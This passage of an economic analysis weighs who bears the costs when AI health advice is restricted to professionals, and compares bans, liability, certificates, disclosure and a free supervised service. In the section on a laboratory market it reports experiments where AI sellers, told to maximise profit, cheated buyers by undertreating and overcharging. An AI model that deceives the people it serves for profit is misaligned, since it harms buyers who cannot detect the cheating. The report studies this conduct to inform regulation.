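The $51 in the first column is an average of the thresholds for two groups. For the 280 people who switch to a clinician, the restriction helps once the expected harm exceeds $37, because they lose the AI answer but gain a visit worth $23. For everyone else the threshold is $60, because they lose the AI answer and get nothing new. This second group includes both well-insured patients who would have seen the clinician anyway and uninsured patients who never see one.

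### Three levels of harm

The table below shows the average change per person at three levels of expected harm. The AI answer is worth $40 when expected harm is $20 (the useful case), $5 when it is $55 (the roughly neutral case) and −$20 when it is $80 (the harmful case).

| Group | AI useful | AI roughly neutral | AI harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured, regular clinician | −$31 | +$4 | +$29 |
| Insured, no regular clinician | −$36 | −$1 | +$24 |
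| Uninsured | −$40 | −$5 | +$20 |
| All 1,000 users together | −$33,197 | +$1,803 | +$26,803 |

Uninsured people do worst individually in every case, but as a group they do not bear most of the cost. If AI is useful, the 145 uninsured users bear $5,800 of the $33,197 total loss, or 17 per cent, while insured people with a regular clinician bear 72 per cent because there are so many of them.

The uninsured also do worst by a margin of only about $9 a person, compared with $30 in the opening example, because so few insured people switch. That makes the ranking fragile, because it assumes that AI is equally good for everyone. If the expected harm were more than about $9 higher for an uninsured user than for an insured one, the two groups would swap places. No trial has measured whether uninsured users face greater harm.

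In the neutral case, insured people with a regular clinician gain only if the restriction leads more than 22 per cent of them (5 divided by 23) to make a visit they would not otherwise have made. The estimate above is 37 per cent, but only 14 per cent of recent users told Gallup that they had skipped a visit because of information from AI. If the share is 14 per cent, insured people with a regular clinician lose about $2 a person, and nobody gains from the restriction unless AI is clearly harmful.

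As in the opening model, the gain in the neutral case requires people to misjudge the AI. In KFF's poll, 69 per cent of people who used AI for health at least monthly were confident that they could tell true information from false, though their confidence does not show whether they can.

### Differences inside each group

The $27 copayment is an average for people with insurance from an employer, and what they pay varies widely. In the same survey, 88 per cent of workers with single coverage have a deductible, an amount averaging $1,955 that they must pay each year before the insurer covers most services. Some plans charge only the copayment for an office visit from the start, but others make the patient pay the full negotiated price until the deductible is met. Chang and Psek put the median negotiated price for the new-patient visit at $168. A patient who has to pay that is hardly better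 off than the uninsured person paying $176, and will also skip the visit.

By contrast, for a person on Medicaid who pays nothing and has a clinician nearby, the visit takes time worth only $30 and has a net value of $50. If 37 per cent of such people switch, the restriction starts to help them when the expected harm reaches $41, the lowest threshold of any group. Poor people could therefore be among the first or the last to gain from a restriction, depending on whether they have Medicaid and a clinician who accepts it.

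The effect would also vary by state for the same reason. CDC's *U.S. Uninsured Rate Unchanged in 2025* (2026) reports that 18.1 per cent of adults under 65 were uninsured in states that had not expanded Medicaid, compared with 9.0 per cent in states that had. With the same rates of AI use as before, about 220 of every 1,000 users under 65 would be uninsured in non-expansion states and 110 in expansion states, so the same law would leave twice as many users without a fallback. Hispanic adults would also be more exposed, since 21.9 per cent of them were uninsured, compared with 8.5 per cent of white adults.

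The estimate may exaggerate how completely price shuts out the uninsured. Norris and colleagues found that 6.0 per cent of adults had gone without needed medical care in the past year because of its cost, a smaller share than had no insurance. Some uninsured people find a cheap clinic, and some have problems worth far more than $80 to treat. But people may not count care for a rash that went away by itself as needed, so the figure probably leaves out many of the small decisions for which people use AI.

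### Who pays for the extra visits?

The restriction sends 280 + 33 = 313 people to a clinician. At the negotiated price of $168, each pays $27 and the insurer pays $141, or $44,133 in total. If costs take up five sevenths of the fee, as in the opening example, the clinician spends $120 on each visit and keeps $48, or $15,024 in total.

| Party | AI useful | AI roughly neutral | AI harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
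| AI users | −$33,197 | +$1,803 | +$26,803 |
| Insurers and premium payers | −$44,133 | −$44,133 | −$44,133 |
| Clinicians | +$15,024 | +$15,024 | +$15,024 |
| Total | −$62,306 | −$27,306 | −$2,306 |

Restricting AI to professionals leaves the parties together slightly worse off, even when AI harms its users on average. They break even only at an expected harm of about $82, well above the break-even point for any group of users. The difference arises because insurance lowers what patients pay for a visit. A visit uses $120 of the clinician's resources and $30 of the patient's time to provide help worth $80, but the patient still goes because it costs them only $57.

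This result depends heavily on valuing the average extra visit at $80. If the average were more than about $150, because some of the rashes turned out to be serious drug reactions, the visits would pay for themselves and the restriction would look much better. A value of $80 is generous for a minor complaint but far too low for an emergency that would otherwise be missed, and nobody knows how many of the 313 visits are emergencies.

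Insurers will pass on most of their cost. There are about 2,760 insured adults for every 1,000 AI users, so the $44,133 comes to roughly $16 per insured adult per year. That is probably too high, since Medicare and Medicaid pay less than private insurers. Even $16 would be hard to notice in an average annual premium of $9,804. Workers pay 18 per cent of that premium directly and their employers pay the rest, though employers may recover some of their share through lower wages. Employers can also raise workers' share of the premium, as 44 per cent of large firms did in 2026 in response to higher projected costs.

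Most insured adults don't use AI for health, so they would help pay for other people's extra visits even though their own use of AI wouldn't change. The gains would go to clinicians, a much smaller group who, like Friedman's barbers, would have more reason to lobby.

### Longer queues

So far the estimate assumes that clinics can add 313 visits. *The volume of outpatient office visits did not increase*, a study of specialties that took up telehealth to different degrees, suggests that they often can't. Total visits stayed level or fell slightly in the specialties that used telehealth most. One likely reason is that most clinicians work fixed schedules, so a new way of reaching them does not create more appointments.

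If the number of appointments is fixed, insurers pay no more and clinicians earn no more unless prices rise. The 313 new visits displace 313 others. If the displaced visits are worth about as much as the new ones, other patients lose what the AI users gain, and the restriction helps people as a whole only when the expected harm exceeds roughly $60. The burden then falls on patients waiting for an appointment, including many who have never used a chatbot, instead of on premium payers.

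A hypothetical clinician is responsible for 2,000 adults and has 12 appointments a day, all taken. About 640 of these adults use AI for health, and a restriction would send 200 of them to the clinician in a year. By the end of the year, the queue would be nearly 17 working days longer. In practice, some people would give up before then, and the clinician might shorten visits or stop taking new patients. New patients would suffer first, and many of them have no regular clinician and are the people the restriction was supposed to send to one.

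Hiring more staff does not always shorten waits. *New patient wait times largely hold flat in 2026* (Harrop, 2026) describes a July poll in which 28 per cent of medical groups reported longer waits than a year before, although most of those that gave details had added staff or made other substantial changes. The number of primary care physicians billing Medicare fell from 138,000 in 2019 to 133,000 in 2024, while the number of advanced practice nurses and physician assistants rose from 258,000 to 348,000. Much of any new capacity would therefore come from nurse practitioners, and it would be harder to expand in states that still require physicians to oversee them.

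Harrop also notes that some primary care physicians have stopped taking insurance and now charge patients a regular fee. People who can afford the fee can avoid the longer queue. Rural patients may fare better than expected. Among Medicare patients looking for a new primary care provider, 57 per cent of rural patients got an appointment within two weeks, compared with 33 per cent of urban patients.

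Restricting AI to professionals might even reduce the number of doctor visits. In KFF's March poll, 16 per cent of adults had used AI to help decide whether to seek care, and cautious chatbots send some people to a doctor unnecessarily. A Swedish study of online doctors, *Short- and intermediate-term impact of DTC telemedicine consultations on subsequent healthcare consumption*, found that their patients' later use of health care rose more than that of similar patients who had seen a doctor in person, mostly within a month. If AI similarly creates more visits than it replaces, a restriction would save insurers money, reduce clinicians' income and shorten waits for appointments. It would also spare some users a needless visit.

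### Fees for supervising AI

If AI were available only through professionals, clinicians could approve its answers for a small fee without a full visit, much as Mexican pharmacies began offering quick consultations when they needed prescriptions to sell antibiotics. If a clinician spent two minutes reading each answer, the review would cost $8 in resources at the earlier cost of $120 per half hour, so a $10 fee would leave the clinician $2.

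The value of a $10 check depends on how many mistakes it catches. In the Kenyan review, clinicians stopped about four in ten pieces of actively harmful AI advice. If approval prevents 40 per cent of the expected harm, H, it is worth 0.4H to the user, which exceeds the fee when H is above $25. In the useful case, with a harm of $20, approval is worth only $8 and the user loses $2. In the harmful case, approval is worth $32 and raises the value of the answer from −$20 to $2 after the fee. Even the uninsured person could afford it. But if clinicians approve answers without reading them, the user pays $10 and gets no protection.

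Clinicians might not offer access to AI unless they are sure of being paid for it. When Medicare's expanded telehealth coverage lapsed during a government shutdown in October 2025, clinicians could still legally hold video visits, but they did not know whether they would be paid. Mehrotra, Barnett and colleagues (2025) report in *Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities at Risk with Government Shutdown* that within 17 days, telehealth's share of visits fell by 24 per cent in traditional Medicare and by 13 per cent in privately run Medicare plans. In some states it fell by 40 per cent or more. The figures do not show what patients did instead, but they suggest that a law allowing AI through professionals would give people little access to it if insurers refused to pay for the professional's time.

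AI companies would lose users, but very little revenue from these answers if they earn only a few cents on each. The larger effect would be on who their customers are. A company that sells to hospitals could offer them the same model and leave much of the liability with the clinician, while a start-up that sells directly to patients would lose its market. Companies would also lose access to the personal records that users upload. KFF found that 41 per cent of people who used AI for health had uploaded information such as test results or doctors' notes, and 77 per cent of all adults were worried about the privacy of such information. The estimate does not include better privacy, which would be a benefit of the restriction.

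### When the danger is to other people

These calculations have left out harm to people other than the user, which could matter even for ordinary health advice. In KFF's May poll, 35 per cent of people who used AI for health at least weekly thought it was probably or definitely true that the measles vaccine has been proven to cause autism, compared with 20 per cent of people who never did. If AI caused the difference, children who never used it could catch measles as a result. But people who distrust doctors may be more likely both to believe the myth and to ask a chatbot, and the poll cannot separate the two explanations.

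For a model that could help someone break into a hospital's computers or make a dangerous pathogen, harm to outsiders is the main consideration. Developers then use restricted release, as Anthropic did when it gave its strongest model for finding software flaws only to selected organisations. Suppose this excludes N people who would each have gained L on average, and that it reduces the expected harm by e for each of the M people who might suffer from misuse. The restriction is worthwhile if

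M × e > N × L.

If restricting AI to professionals costs 10 million people $40 each, the total loss is $400 million, or five cents per person when spread over 8 billion people. If the restriction also lowered the chance of a $40 billion attack by one percentage point, it would prevent $400 million in expected harm.

This changes the balance because a restriction can be justified even if the users it excludes have judged the model correctly. In the health estimate, a restriction could help users only if they misjudged the advice. Here, a security engineer may know exactly what the model is worth and pose no danger, but excluding them can still be justified by what one other user might do. Showing that most users are careful and competent is therefore a strong argument against closing access to health advice, but a weak one against restricted release.

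People who have never heard of the model also benefit, while those who narrowly miss the list of approved users lose out. Small firms are more likely to be left off because some vetting costs are the same regardless of the applicant's size. If an application takes $20,000 of staff and legal time, that is 0.02 per cent of revenue for a firm with $100 million in revenue, but 4 per cent for one with $500,000. A small security company may then lose customers to a larger rival that has access.

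The protection is less evenly spread than the formula implies. Suppose attackers will get a comparable model six months after the developer finishes its own. An organisation on the list repairs its software in one month, long before the attackers are ready. An organisation off the list gets the model at the same time as the attackers and needs three months for its repairs, so it is exposed for three months. If the developer had released the model to everyone on the first day, the listed organisation would have been exposed for one month and the unlisted one for the same three, so the restriction only delays the unlisted organisation's exposure.

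An organisation without access still gains if it runs the same software as organisations that have access. A small clinic benefits when somebody repairs a flaw in its operating system or web browser, but it gets no such help with a booking program that only a few clinics use. Poorer countries face the same problem on a larger scale if few of their companies and public bodies have access and their governments depend on old or locally written software. They may also be most at risk from an open release, because a hospital without security staff could not use the model to defend itself even if it had access. Restricted release could therefore help such a hospital but harm a capable software company in the same city.

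Adding up losses in dollars will make poorer countries' losses look small. If a clinic in a poor country can pay only $2 for AI access that a clinic in a rich country would pay $40 for, its loss of access is counted as one-twentieth as bad, even if the same number of patients depend on each clinic. A government that cares equally about those patients would have to give the poorer clinic's loss more weight.

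Most of the figures needed to estimate the costs and benefits properly are missing. The most important are the chance that open release would lead to a serious attack and how far restriction lowers it, given that attackers might steal the model or wait for another company's. The estimate would also require knowing how long it takes for a comparable model to become public, how many organisations were refused access, by size and country, and how much of the software that excluded organisations use was repaired in the meantime. Developers and the organisations on their access lists already have some of this information and could publish totals without describing any unrepaired flaws.

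## Which forms of restriction change who pays?

The estimate for 1,000 AI users was based on the simplest kind of restriction, which closes direct access and leaves people to find a professional themselves. Other designs divide the costs differently, and some leave direct access open.

### Bans and professional approval

A full ban does the most harm to people who cannot afford an alternative. If it also covers professionals' own use of AI, as the Illinois ban on AI therapy largely does, people who reach a professional get no AI help either. The best defence of a ban is that it protects people who would ignore every warning, but it protects them only if they don't switch to something worse.

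Requiring a professional to approve an AI tool's work adds the professional's fee to the price of the tool. Amir, Chriki and Omer (2026), in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, object that the fee can price out the people who most need cheap help, and that reviewers cannot keep up with the number of users. In their example, an airline owes a man $50 for a cancelled flight. A lawyer would charge $500, but a $10 AI tool makes the claim worth pursuing. If a lawyer had to approve the tool's work and charged even $45, the man would spend $55 to recover $50.

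Reviewers may also grow complacent, which could explain why the Kenyan clinicians stopped only four in ten harmful suggestions. One response is to require approval only where the loss from a mistake could far exceed the cost of the review. That would cover a reply to an eviction notice, where a tenant could lose their home, but not a letter to an airline, where a mistake might cost $50.

### An experiment with liability

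Liability leaves direct access open but makes the provider responsible for bad advice. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) tested a strong version of this rule in a laboratory market for a credence good. Four sellers compete for four buyers in each group. Each buyer has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and only the seller can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 points and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both. Sellers post a price for each treatment. Buyers then choose a seller, or stay out of the market and keep 1.6 points. Those who buy pay the seller's price and receive 10 points only if the treatment works.

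With no rule, a seller could give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Under verifiability, buyers could see which treatment they got, so the seller had to charge the matching price. The seller could still give a treatment too weak for the problem. Under liability, the seller had to solve the problem but could still overcharge.

About 300 people played as sellers and 300 as buyers, for real money. Other buyers faced one of several versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, which Erlei told to earn as much as possible for the seller. About 200 buyers faced each version. One version had only the game's instructions, and the others also had data from earlier games, either between AI systems or between people. The table shows the average total earnings of four buyers. Together, they would have earned 6.4 if they had stayed out.

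| Seller | No rule | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 7.4 | 8.6 | 10.1 |
| AI with instructions only | 3.6 | 5.2 | 7.6 |
| AI with data from AI games | −0.8 | 5.1 | 13.7 |
| AI with data from human games | −0.3 | 4.8 | 7.6 |

The AI's prices explain the losses. With no rule, the version that had only instructions charged 5 points and always gave the cheap treatment. Buyers with a small problem gained 5 and buyers with a big one lost 5, so the average was

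½(10 − 5) + ½(0 − 5) = 0,

which is less than the 1.6 for staying out. Under liability the same AI charged 8, and every buyer gained 2.

That is only 0.4 more than staying out. The four AI sellers together earned 12.4 points, compared with 5.2 for human sellers under the same rule. Only the AI with data from AI games, which charged 6, left buyers better off than human sellers did. Liability protected buyers from paying for a useless treatment but didn't ensure a good price.

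Verifiability helped much less. The AI with data from human games set prices that gave it the same profit from either treatment, so it had nothing to gain by undertreating buyers. Buyers trusted it about as much as they trusted human sellers, but it still gave every buyer the cheap treatment.

### How far can a laboratory market be trusted?

The game's liability rule was much stronger than any real law. Sellers could not leave a problem unsolved, so buyers never had to prove a mistake or pay a lawyer. Sellers also diagnosed every problem perfectly, whereas a real chatbot may give bad advice because it misdiagnoses the problem, and no rule can guarantee a correct diagnosis. Sellers could not turn buyers away either, so the experiment could not show whether liability makes firms withdraw.

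Erlei's instruction to maximise the seller's income fits a chatbot that earns commission on what it recommends better than one that people pay for by monthly subscription. The results are good evidence that buyers need protection when a seller can profit from cheating they cannot detect, but little evidence of how much an actual liability law would help.

The basic pattern also appeared when Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had a newer model, GPT-5.1, play both buyers and sellers. In single-round games, liability again brought every buyer into the market, while most markets without it broke down. Over 16 rounds, falling prices attracted most buyers even without liability, but sellers kept cheating unless they were instructed to care about buyers. Letting buyers recognise a seller from earlier rounds made no consistent difference to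 how well the buyers did.

### Who pays when firms are liable?

A firm that has to pay for harm will try to recover the money through its prices. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that sells access to other firms. In one case, making the developer liable raises its access fees but leaves profits and spending on safety unchanged.

Malpractice law offers some evidence. If liability drives doctors away, limits on damages should bring them back. Matsa (2007), in *Does Malpractice Liability Keep the Doctor Away?*, used physician counts from 1970 to 2000 and found that such limits made no difference to the supply of physicians for the average resident. A Kellogg Insight article of the same name explains that the limits reduced doctors' insurance premiums by only about the value of one patient visit a week, equivalent to a 1 per cent change in the fee for a typical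 visit, and that doctors can adjust their fees when such costs change. *Damage Caps and the Labor Supply of Physicians* (2016) likewise found no overall increase in physician supply in nine states that adopted limits between 2002 and 2005.

In remote areas, by contrast, Matsa found that limits on damages increased the number of specialists by 10 to 12 per cent. Rural doctors face more claims each, probably because they have more patients, and may find it harder to raise their fees. The developer of a free chatbot has no fee to raise, so it may respond more like these rural specialists and withdraw the riskiest answers.

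Liability can also reduce the use of AI for particular patients. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) models a physician who is liable for following a wrong AI recommendation if the tool is less accurate for that patient's group. As liability rises from a low level, the physician uses AI less for these patients, but as it rises further, the developer improves the tool's accuracy for them and use recovers. Weak liability could therefore be worse for disadvantaged patients than no liability or strong liability, though nobody has measured where real laws fall on this scale. Requiring the tool to be equally accurate for both groups can hurt both, because the developer may make it much worse for one group and only slightly better for the other.

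Poor users also have trouble collecting what a firm owes them. Amir and colleagues note that many providers disclaim liability in their terms of service, and that a small start-up may not have the money to compensate everyone. Suing also requires a lawyer, which the user could not afford in the first place. Amir and colleagues propose insurance that pays users directly. If an AI error got a $5,000 small claim dismissed, the insurer would make sure the user received $5,000, and the provider would pay $1,000 of it. The insurance could begin by covering mistakes that are easy to establish, such as missed filing deadlines.

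Insurance would also make the price reflect the danger. Suppose an AI answer benefits the user by $60, the insurer compensates users for all harm, and the provider charges the expected harm plus a fifth of that amount for administration. If the expected harm is $20, the answer costs $24 and the user keeps $36, compared with $40 from free direct use. If the expected harm is $80, the answer costs $96 and nobody buys it, including people who would never have noticed the danger.

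This works only if money can make up for the harm and the insurer can estimate the risk. An insurer can predict the cost of many unrelated mistakes, but one fault in a popular model could produce a million claims at once.

### Would a certificate guide people's choices?

Friedman wanted certificates to inform people without excluding anyone. The economists Chiara Farronato, Brad Larsen and two colleagues tested whether people use such information when they hire someone for home improvements. According to Stanford News' *The value of occupational licensing dims in the online world*, they examined more than a million requests on an online platform in 2015. The platform added verified licences to professionals' profiles at effectively random times, which let the researchers isolate the effect on hiring and find that there was essentially none. Customers preferred professionals with more reviews,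 higher ratings and lower prices.

In a separate survey of more than 5,200 people who had hired such a professional, fewer than 1 per cent put the licence among their top three reasons for the choice. States with stricter licensing had fewer bids and higher prices, but customers were no more satisfied.

If people ignore an electrician's licence, they may ignore a chatbot's certificate too. Larsen suggests that customers may give licences little attention because licensing laws already work well enough, an explanation that would not apply to an unregulated chatbot. Relying on reviews is also riskier for medical advice than for painting. A customer can see uneven paint, but patients' ratings of chatbot conversations did not reliably match clinicians' in the study by Tan and colleagues.

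*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) found more interest in official approval. In the study, 340 American patients saw labels for an imaginary watch app that uses AI to detect an irregular heartbeat. Information about regulatory approval, clinician oversight, good performance or added value made patients 14 to 19 per cent more likely to trust the app. However, the choices were hypothetical, and the labels showed no prices or customer reviews, which mattered most on the home improvement platform.

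Certification may also favour large firms. If testing costs $500,000, a company with 10 million users pays 5 cents per user, while one with 10,000 pays $50. A public body could reduce this gap by paying for the tests or by charging firms according to their number of users. An uncertified firm could still trade, and would lose little if the public ignored certificates. Small firms would suffer more if hospitals or insurers demanded them.

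A certificate that people did use could also shift income between firms. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models two firms that build competing products on one developer's AI. In the model, policies that strengthen competition on quality always benefit consumers, but they raise the developer's profits and reduce those of the two firms.

### Credentials for a single service

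A credential could also cover one AI-assisted service instead of a whole profession. Lovén suggests certifying particular ways of working with AI, making the holder strictly liable for any AI output they sign, or auditing the whole process. This resembles aviation, where a pilot's certificate is separate from the rating for a type of aircraft. A pharmacist might qualify to run an AI-assisted rash service but not to treat anything else. Shorter training should mean lower fees, so part of the burden would move from patients to the professionals who now charge more.

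The AI licence that Penn LDI describes is similarly narrow. It would specify what the system may do, for which patients and with how much supervision, and a hospital could switch it off if local results were poor. In another Penn LDI article, Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter support licensing particularly for AI that acts without human supervision. Utah's prescription pilot also permits one service at a time, but Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls it a flawed way to regulate.

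Patients do not know which service they need, so a person may bring a dangerous drug reaction to a service qualified only for minor rashes. Chan and Chen found the clearest harm from nurse practitioners' care among patients with few other illnesses, so a case that looks simple is not necessarily safe. Before approving a service, regulators could test how reliably it refers patients it is not qualified to treat. Arrow expected partial licences to be hard to enforce, but software can record every case, which should make inspection easier.

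Existing professionals might also try to keep the list of permitted services short. The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) would require a supermajority for any rule restricting what medical AI may do. This would make it harder for physicians to use such rules to protect their income, but it could delay the response to a real danger.

### Disclosure and limits for people at risk

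Disclosure costs firms very little, and users who ignore it still bear the harm. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), readers of AI advice rated their trust at 3.94 out of 5 on average, and trust was generally high with or without a disclaimer. In *But it sounded confident* (2026), Denecke and Gabarron asked 115 people about 15 invented chatbot conversations and found that disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion. They did not vary the disclaimers independently of the advice, so their results cannot isolate the disclaimers' effect. Thirty-six per cent of participants believed one piece of inaccurate advice about a headache with disturbed vision, which can be an emergency.

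Disclosure worked better in another part of Erlei's experiment, where human sellers could hand their decisions to an AI and choose its goal. With no rule against cheating, 53 per cent of buyers chose an AI set to maximise the seller's income when they could not see its goal, but only 11 per cent did when they could see it. Buyers' average earnings rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points. The disclosure helped buyers choose between sellers, whereas telling a user "I am not a doctor" does not give them a better alternative. The disclosure also had to be true, so a real scheme would need someone to check firms' claims about their products.

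Limits for minors or people in crisis leave most adults' access unchanged. The burden falls on people who may be in the greatest danger but have few alternatives, such as a teenager who can't see a therapist without telling a parent. Software also makes mistakes about who is in crisis. Suppose 20 of 1,000 people who discuss their mental health with a chatbot are in crisis. If the software identifies 18 of them but also flags 5 per cent of the other 980, or 49 people, nearly three quarters of the 67 people flagged are not in crisis. If the chatbot simply stops answering, all 67 are cut off. If it keeps responding and connects them to a free crisis line, the 18 reach a human and the 49 lose very little.

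### A free supervised service

Restricting direct use has a different effect if the government also pays for an alternative. Suppose the uninsured person can send questions to a free service where AI drafts an answer and a clinician checks it, asking for another photograph if necessary. The check takes five minutes and costs taxpayers $20, at the earlier rate of $120 per half hour. The user loses $10 worth of time, and the clinician prevents 60 per cent of the expected harm, H. Compared with free direct use, the change for this person is

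(60 − 0.4H − 10) − (60 − H) = 0.6H − 10.

The table compares this with other designs, using the same assumptions about the AI as before.

| Design | Change if AI is useful (H = 20) | Change if AI is harmful (H = 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Ban with no affordable alternative | −$40 | +$20 |
| Approval for a $10 fee, preventing 40% of harm | −$2 | +$22 |
| Liability with full insurance | −$4 | +$20 |
| Certificate or disclosure that users understand | $0 | +$20 |
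| Certificate or disclosure that users ignore | $0 | $0 |
| Free supervised service | +$2 | +$38 |

The uninsured person now gains in both cases, but taxpayers pay $20 each time. When AI is useful, that $20 leaves the person only $2 better off than direct access would. The benefit exceeds the full cost only when H is above $50. If clinicians prevented only 40 per cent of the harm, as in the paid version, this person would lose $2 when AI is useful.

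For the 145 uninsured people among 1,000 AI users, the free service would cost $2,900 and take about 12 hours of clinicians' time a year. The cost is far less than the $44,133 insurers would pay under the simple restriction. But free services often run short of money, and American legal aid organisations turn away about half of eligible applicants. If this service also turned away half of the uninsured users, and they still could not use AI directly, those it served would each gain $2 when AI is useful and those it turned away would each lose $40, an average loss of $19. Eligibility rules could exclude more people, much as residency requirements may have cancelled the benefit of recognising out-of-state licences. A legislature could limit these losses by allowing direct use whenever the free service cannot answer within a day.
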